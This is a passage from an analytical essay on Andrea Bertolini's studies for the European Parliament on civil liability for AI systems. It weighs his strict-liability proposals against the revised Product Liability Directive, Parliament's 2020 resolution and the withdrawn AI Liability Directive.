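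He says that the EU should choose between the two, but doesn't say which it should pick. The choice matters more to an owner injured in her own car than to the pedestrian. If the law makes the owner the single responsible party, she cannot claim from herself, and compulsory third-party insurance does not cover the driver. She would need first-party insurance, which the UK law requires, or would have to prove a defect against the carmaker. For pedestrians, countries that combine strict liability for owners with compulsory insurance already come close to his one-stop shop. His reform would make the most difference where liability still depends on fault.

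### The technology-selection effect

Whether the carmaker or the owner pays for accidents may also influence which cars companies build. Bertolini and Riccaboni (2020), in *Grounding the case for a European approach*, call this the "technology-selection effect" of liability rules. In the JURI study, Bertolini describes the alternatives as cars with no human driver and cars in which automation is optional. A plausible reason is that a carmaker that pays for every accident would want to remove the steering wheel, because it cannot control how a human uses it, and would have less reason to do so if owners paid.

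Bertolini and Riccaboni infer that liability law always favours some technologies over others. They conclude that the EU needs uniform rules, because carmakers will face a divided market if Germany's rules favour one kind of car and Italy's another. They also find that none of the national laws they examine fully matches the risk-management approach.

Their argument is in tension with Bertolini's view that liability does little to make producers careful. If the prospect of paying damages can persuade a carmaker to remove the steering wheel, it might also persuade it to fit better sensors. He could reply that safety regulation dictates the sensors but lets the company decide about the steering wheel. That reply would be reasonable where the safety rules are detailed, but he admits that they are underdeveloped for some new technologies.

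### His quarrel with the Commission's experts

Other experts also advised the EU on these questions. In 2019 a group appointed by the Commission proposed strict liability for whoever operates a technology that exposes others to an increased risk, often with compulsory insurance. Operators of less dangerous technologies would be liable only for fault. The group also distinguished the person using the technology from a "back-end" operator, such as a service provider, which may have more control over it.

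Bertolini agreed that liability should follow control of the risk, and he supported the group's proposal to abolish the development-risk defence. He objected to dividing technologies by level of risk, first in the JURI study and then in a 2021 article with Episcopo. The experts defined a high-risk technology as one that may typically cause "significant harm", judged by how frequent and severe the harm is, but they set no threshold for either, and new machines would have no data on them. They mentioned vehicles and drones as candidates for strict liability but mostly excluded stationary industrial robots, although a fast robotic arm can kill someone.

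He also thinks the division gets the incentives backwards. Someone with a serious injury has good reason to sue even if the case is complicated, while someone with a small loss will give up unless the claim is easy, so strict liability may be more useful for small losses. The argument is clever but doesn't fully support his position, because a seriously injured victim may still lose if she cannot prove fault, and losing will hurt her more than it would someone with a small loss.

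He criticises the experts' rules on evidence more strongly. They suggested that if a victim has shown that a machine caused the harm, the producer should have to prove that the machine had no defect when proving one would be disproportionately difficult. Bertolini replies that causation is usually the hardest part to prove. The experts also wanted machines to record their operations, with the burden of proof shifting if the operator withheld the data. He points out that a company could comply by handing over an enormous file that the victim cannot afford to have analysed.

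### What Parliament asked for in October 2020

On 20 October 2020 Parliament voted by 626 to 25, with 40 abstentions, to ask the Commission for a regulation on AI liability. Axel Voss, a member of JURI, had written the report. The text, as summarised by Parltrack, a website that follows Parliament's work, shares several of Bertolini's aims but has a different structure.

| Question | Bertolini, July 2020 | Parliament, October 2020 |
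|---|---|---|
| Which technologies? | Separate rules for each class, only where existing law fails | One regulation for all AI systems |
| Who pays the victim? | One party, named in advance for each class | The "frontend" operator, the "backend" operator or both |
| When? | Strict liability where reform is needed | Strict liability for high-risk systems, fault-based liability for the rest |
| Who must insure? | Depends on the class, with funds as an alternative | Operators of high-risk systems |
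| Are damages capped? | Only where useful, in proportion to the risk | For high-risk systems, €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage or certain economic losses |
| What about the Product Liability Directive? | Revise it, but do not rely on it | Revise it alongside the new regulation |

Bertolini and Parliament both wanted EU-wide rules that place liability on someone who controls the risk. For systems outside the high-risk group, Parliament would presume the operator was at fault unless it proved otherwise. That helps the victim, but it is still fault-based liability, which Bertolini wanted to avoid where a technology needed new rules.

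Parliament's "high-risk" category predates the one in the EU AI Act. It covered autonomous systems with a significant potential to cause harm at random, beyond what people can reasonably expect. Parliament wanted a complete list of these systems, reviewed at least every six months, but left the list empty. *AI and Civil Liability*, a commentary published by the AI-Regulation Chair, notes that because the caps apply only to high-risk systems, a victim in a country with generous rules, such as France or Belgium, could recover more for harm from a less dangerous system. Bertolini had warned in July that a single cap for different technologies could leave victims with too little.

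The points in common do not show that Parliament followed him. JURI had discussed a draft on 27 April 2020, almost three months before his study came out. Under that draft, liability already fell on a "deployer" who controls the risk and benefits from the system. In the study, Bertolini criticised the term for covering too many people. Parliament later replaced it with two kinds of operator, but this was close to the distinction the experts had drawn in 2019 and still did not give the victim one party to sue. Parliament sided with the experts where he and they disagreed most, on a general regime and on the division by risk.

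His earlier appearances may have helped familiarise JURI with the idea of risk management. But placing liability on the party that can manage a risk at the lowest cost is an old idea in law and economics, so the experts could have reached it without him.

In 2022 the Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive instead of the regulation that Parliament had requested. The directive would have kept fault-based liability and made fault easier to prove, the kind of solution that Bertolini had criticised in the experts' report.

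## What did his 2025 study propose, and what has happened since?

In February 2025, the Commission announced plans to withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive. Parliament published Bertolini's fullest response to the proposal, a new study for JURI, on 24 July. In it, he calls for strict liability for high-risk AI systems, placed on a single operator.

He describes EU policy since 2017 as "a great reversal". Parliament's robotics resolution put binding liability rules first and left most other matters to voluntary ethical principles. After Ursula von der Leyen's first Commission took office in 2019, the EU made safety requirements binding through the AI Act and gave liability lower priority. Of the two liability directives that the Commission proposed in 2022, the EU adopted only the revised Product Liability Directive, so much of his case depends on showing that this directive is not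 enough.

### What the revised Product Liability Directive leaves out

The revised directive, adopted in October 2024, defines software as a product, so it covers AI. When judges decide whether a product is defective, they must consider whether it continues to learn after sale and how it interacts with other connected devices. The directive also removes the €500 threshold for property damage.

Victims get some help with evidence. If a claim looks plausible, the court can order the producer to disclose what it knows. The court presumes a defect if the producer refuses, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules, or if it obviously malfunctions in normal use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that they are likely. The producer can rebut any of these presumptions.

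Bertolini objects that the victim's claim still depends on the product being unsafe. An MRI scanner that short-circuits and injures a patient is unsafe, but he thinks diagnostic software that overlooks a lesion on the scan has merely performed badly, which the directive does not cover unless a court stretches the definition. This example is weaker than he suggests, because the revised text requires courts to consider any failure of a product to fulfil its purpose if that purpose is to prevent damage, and a patient's lawyer could argue that diagnostic software is such a product.

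His other two objections are stronger. One is that the development-risk defence survives. Bertolini accepts that a producer who could not have discovered the defect has done nothing wrong, but he argues that the victim hasn't either, and that only the producer could have planned for the cost.

The directive also still excludes damage to the defective product itself. In a 2016 Italian case, a camper van worth more than €70,000 caught fire, and the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest civil court, considered compensation only for the belongings inside. In a crash involving an automated car, the car itself would also usually be the most valuable thing damaged.

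He also thinks the new presumptions are too vague. On the same facts, one judge might presume both the defect and the causal link, so that the producer pays once the victim has proved the damage, while another might presume neither. Companies could not estimate their liability in advance, and victims would not know whether suing was worth the cost. This is a fair criticism of the drafting, but it is in tension with his prediction that the revised directive will be used as rarely as the old one, because if some courts are generous, more victims will sue in them.

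### 798 cases

Bertolini takes the old directive's record from an evaluation that Ernst & Young and two other consultancies wrote for the Commission in 2018. They found 798 cases in 25 member states between 2000 and 2016, or about two per country per year. In a fifth of the judgments, courts instead applied contract law, general tort law or some other special rule. When courts applied the directive, claimants won no more than 60% of the time.

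The success rate is the weakest evidence among these figures, because parties tend to settle the clear cases and leave the doubtful ones to the courts. The fifth of judgments decided on other grounds is more telling, because these claimants had been hurt by a product and had gone to court, yet the law written for them did not decide their cases.

Bertolini also compares Europe with the United States, where product liability rules are similar but claimants bring tens of thousands of cases a year. He doubts that European products are that much safer, and attributes the gap to higher American damages, class actions and lawyers who take a share of the winnings. That is plausible, but if those features determine how often people sue, changing the liability rule as he proposes may do less for European victims than he hopes. He would answer that a clear enough rule makes companies and insurers pay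 without a lawsuit.

### How the AI Liability Directive would have worked

The AI Liability Directive would have added two procedural tools to each country's fault-based rules.

One was disclosure, under which a person harmed by a high-risk AI system could ask a court to order its provider or deployer to release evidence. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name, and a deployer is an organisation or professional that uses it. The claimant first had to make every proportionate effort to get the evidence directly, and had to show that the claim was plausible. If the defendant then disobeyed the court, the judge would presume that it had breached its duty of care, but not that the breach had caused the harm.

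The other tool was a presumption about causation, which had three conditions:

1. The defendant had breached a duty meant to prevent this kind of damage. For a provider of a high-risk system, that meant certain AI Act duties, such as using training data of adequate quality or allowing effective human oversight.
2. The breach had probably influenced what the AI system did.
3. What the system did, or failed to do, had caused the damage.

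If the claimant established all three, the court would presume the link between the breach and the system's behaviour, and the defendant could try to disprove it.

Bertolini thinks the third condition defeats the purpose of the presumption. Suppose a partly automated car leaves the road in a bend and hits a parked vehicle. Its owner would have to show that the automated system caused the crash, when the driver might have switched it off or ignored a warning to take over. That is usually the hardest thing to prove, and the owner would have to prove it before getting any help from the presumption. A court could avoid the problem by treating the whole car as the AI system, but then the presumption would cover accidents that merely happened while someone was using AI.

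He expected few claimants to go to this trouble for a presumption that the defendant could rebut, especially where national law offered them something simpler. He also thought the directive would interfere with national law more than the Commission admitted. For example, courts normally judge a doctor by what a competent colleague would have done, but under the proposal they might judge a doctor using a high-risk diagnostic system by whether she had followed its instructions.

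Part of his criticism is too broad. He argues that the presumption would not cover a defendant who broke an ordinary traffic rule or professional standard while using AI, because only AI-specific duties counted. That was true of claims against providers and deployers of high-risk systems. For other claims, the proposal referred to any duty of care in EU or national law directly intended to prevent the damage. However, his point about the third condition applies to both kinds of claim, and it is enough to explain why many victims would have gained little.

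### One operator for each high-risk system

Instead of these tools, Bertolini wants a rule that does not depend on fault or defects. The operator, who controls the AI system and benefits economically from its use, would pay for the harm the system causes. The only certain defence would be force majeure, an extraordinary event beyond anyone's control, though he is open to another for cases where the victim was completely reckless. He would not cap damages, and victims could also claim for damage to the AI system itself. The operator might then recover its money from the manufacturer by combining many small payouts caused by the same design flaw into one claim, which no single victim could afford to bring.

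This is the risk-management approach of his 2020 study, except that he now accepts a division by level of risk because the high-risk category is already in EU law. He would still prefer separate rules for each class of application, and he doubts that the AI Act's high-risk list is based on any real measurement of danger. He adds two conditions. Some authority should certify whether a system is high-risk, because the AI Act lets providers of certain systems document their own conclusion that their systems are not. And there should be no second liability regime for all other AI, because it would cover even smart toothbrushes.

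He is less firm about making a single operator liable. He suggests that the law could make both providers and deployers liable, for consistency with the AI Act. He says this would not confuse victims, because they would know whether they were using a product sold under a company's name or dealing with a professional using the system. That seems right for a patient in a hospital or the buyer of a household robot. But the provider is often also the developer, so this version would put much of the liability back on producers, though victims would not have to prove a defect.

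Bertolini allows almost no defences because he still relies on regulation, not liability, to keep products safe. He also relies on companies' concern for their reputation, citing Boeing, which lost market value as soon as news spread that a design flaw in the 737 MAX was behind two crashes. The case gives his view only limited support, because the aircraft had passed certification and the damage to Boeing's reputation after the first crash did not prevent the second. He develops his argument in the book *Intelligenza artificiale e responsabilità civile* (2025, although the study dates it to 2024), which also discusses legal personhood for AI in fields such as capital markets and intellectual property.

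### A crash with several possible culprits

The study uses an example to show what each reform would change, loosely based on the Austrian driver whose death Bertolini had mentioned to JURI in 2014. In the example, a man with two bionic arms drives off the road, hits an obstacle and dies. He may have steered badly. An arm may have misread the signal from his nerves, or the maintenance company may have serviced it incorrectly. He may have missed a service appointment, or failed to correct a malfunction he had been trained to handle.

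Under Parliament's 2020 proposal, several of these parties, including the man himself, might count as operators, and they would be jointly liable. Bertolini replies that joint liability works only if each of them is individually liable. In the textbook case, two hunters fire at the same moment and one bullet hits a third hunter, but nobody can tell who fired it. The car crash is more like finding a body in the forest without knowing whether the person was shot, attacked by a wolf or struck by a falling branch.

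He gives the EU four options. If the arms count as a high-risk AI system, each option would leave the man's family in a different position.

- Option 1 is to withdraw the AI Liability Directive. The family could sue the manufacturer of the arms under the revised Product Liability Directive and hope that the court presumed a defect. Any claim against the maintenance company would depend on national law. Some countries, such as Italy, have strict liability for hazardous activities, which a court might apply, while in others the family would probably have to prove fault.
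- Option 2 is to adopt the directive unchanged. The family could also ask for the provider's records and look for a breach of the AI Act. They would still have to prove that an arm, and not the man's driving, had caused the crash.
- Option 3 is to add an EU fault-based rule for high-risk systems. It would define fault as the breach of listed duties, so the family would not have to work with a national definition. If the provider had complied with all of them, it would probably owe nothing.
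- Option 4 is strict liability. The company that supplied the arms under its own name would pay even if it had done everything correctly. It could then recover the money from the maintenance company if poor servicing was to blame.

The family does best under option 4, but not as well as Bertolini implies when he writes that his model would avoid complex questions of causation. The model settles which company pays, but not whether the arms contributed to the crash, and he agrees that a manufacturer should not pay for an accident caused entirely by the driver. Unless lawmakers also presumed that the arms contributed, the family and the company could still end up arguing about it. The no-fault scheme he proposed in 2014 left the same question open.

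### Why he preferred no directive to this one

Bertolini ranks strict liability first and the new fault-based rule second, as an acceptable compromise. He rejects the other two options, adopting the directive unchanged and withdrawing it. He expects victims to rely on national law and countries' rules to diverge under either option. He considers adoption worse because once the EU had a law on AI liability, however weak, it would be harder to persuade anyone to pass a better one.

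This is a political forecast, and there are reasons to doubt it. The proposal required the Commission to review whether AI also needed strict liability and compulsory insurance five years after the directive took effect in the member states. That would have given him a fixed date for reopening the question. He also predicts that withdrawal would take liability off the EU's agenda for a long time, while national rules became harder to replace. By his own account, both options delay a better law, and the case for ranking one below the other is weak.

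### The case against him

Officially, the Commission withdrew the proposal because it expected no agreement on the text. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the EU had proposed "a lot of digital rules and we need to simplify them". The Commission also feared that a directive would still leave Europe with different rules, because each country writes a directive into its own law.

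Members of the European Parliament disagreed about whether to continue with the proposal. Axel Voss, who was leading JURI's work on it, wanted to continue. The committee on the internal market and consumer protection called the directive premature and unnecessary in May 2025, and urged JURI to recommend rejecting it. Agence Europe's *European Parliament wants to resurrect AI Liability Directive, with some fundamental changes* reports that many members criticised the withdrawal, but its headline attributes Bertolini's recommendation to Parliament as a whole. The study carries a notice that its opinions are the author's own.

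Bertolini responds to concerns about overregulation by arguing that doing nothing also produces too many rules, because a company selling across Europe has to follow each country's law. He thinks the AI Act is the more obvious burden, and cites estimates that complying with it costs a company an average of €400,000 at the start and €20,000 to €100,000 a year afterwards. He writes that liability rules "cannot, by definition, increase costs", since a company pays only for harm it causes.

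That last claim is too strong. Under strict liability, companies bear losses that would otherwise fall on victims, and they would have to buy insurance before any accident happened. It may be right to make them pay, but the premium would still matter to a small firm. His answer on fragmentation is better. If the problem with a directive is that countries apply it differently, the EU can pass a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. He says this would be the ideal form for strict liability.

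Parliament's research service offered a different alternative in an impact assessment published on 19 September 2024. The assessment recommended a broader law, according to Agence Europe's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability*, and criticised the Commission for not analysing the policy options properly, according to Linklaters' *Tackling AI liability*. It proposed a mixture of fault-based and strict liability, and suggested turning the directive into a regulation on liability for software. Its positions on strict liability and the form of the law are close to Bertolini's, but he wants a narrow rule.

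He counts this assessment as part of an "absolute" consensus among the EU's experts in favour of strict liability. His own comparison of six expert reports does not support "absolute", because four recommend a separate strict liability rule for advanced technologies and two do not address the question. One of the four is his own 2020 study.

### Since July 2025

The Commission later withdrew the proposal, as Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high-risk AI systems* notes. The EU therefore has the outcome Bertolini ranked third of four. In October 2026 Brando Benifei, who had helped lead Parliament's work on the AI Act, renewed his call for liability rules, but a new law would need a proposal from the Commission.

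Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring the revised Product Liability Directive into national law. The directive covers products that enter the market after that date, and the 1985 rules still apply to older ones. Courts will need some years to produce enough judgments to check his prediction that victims will seldom use the new rules.

His warning about divergent national laws is easier to check, for example in Italy. The Senate had already passed the government's AI bill when he appeared before the Italian parliament on 6 May 2025. Two months later, he cited the bill in his study as a sign of fragmentation to come. The bill became law that September and instructs the government to protect people injured by AI, possibly through special rules on the burden of proof. A draft decree on AI liability followed in 2026.

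So Italy has begun to do what he said countries would do if the EU withdrew. This has not yet created the fragmented market he fears. For that, other countries would have to adopt rules different enough to change what companies sell or charge there. Germany's rules on automated driving cover only one technology. If Italy mainly adjusts the burden of proof, it will be trying nationally the kind of remedy he thought would help few victims across the EU.
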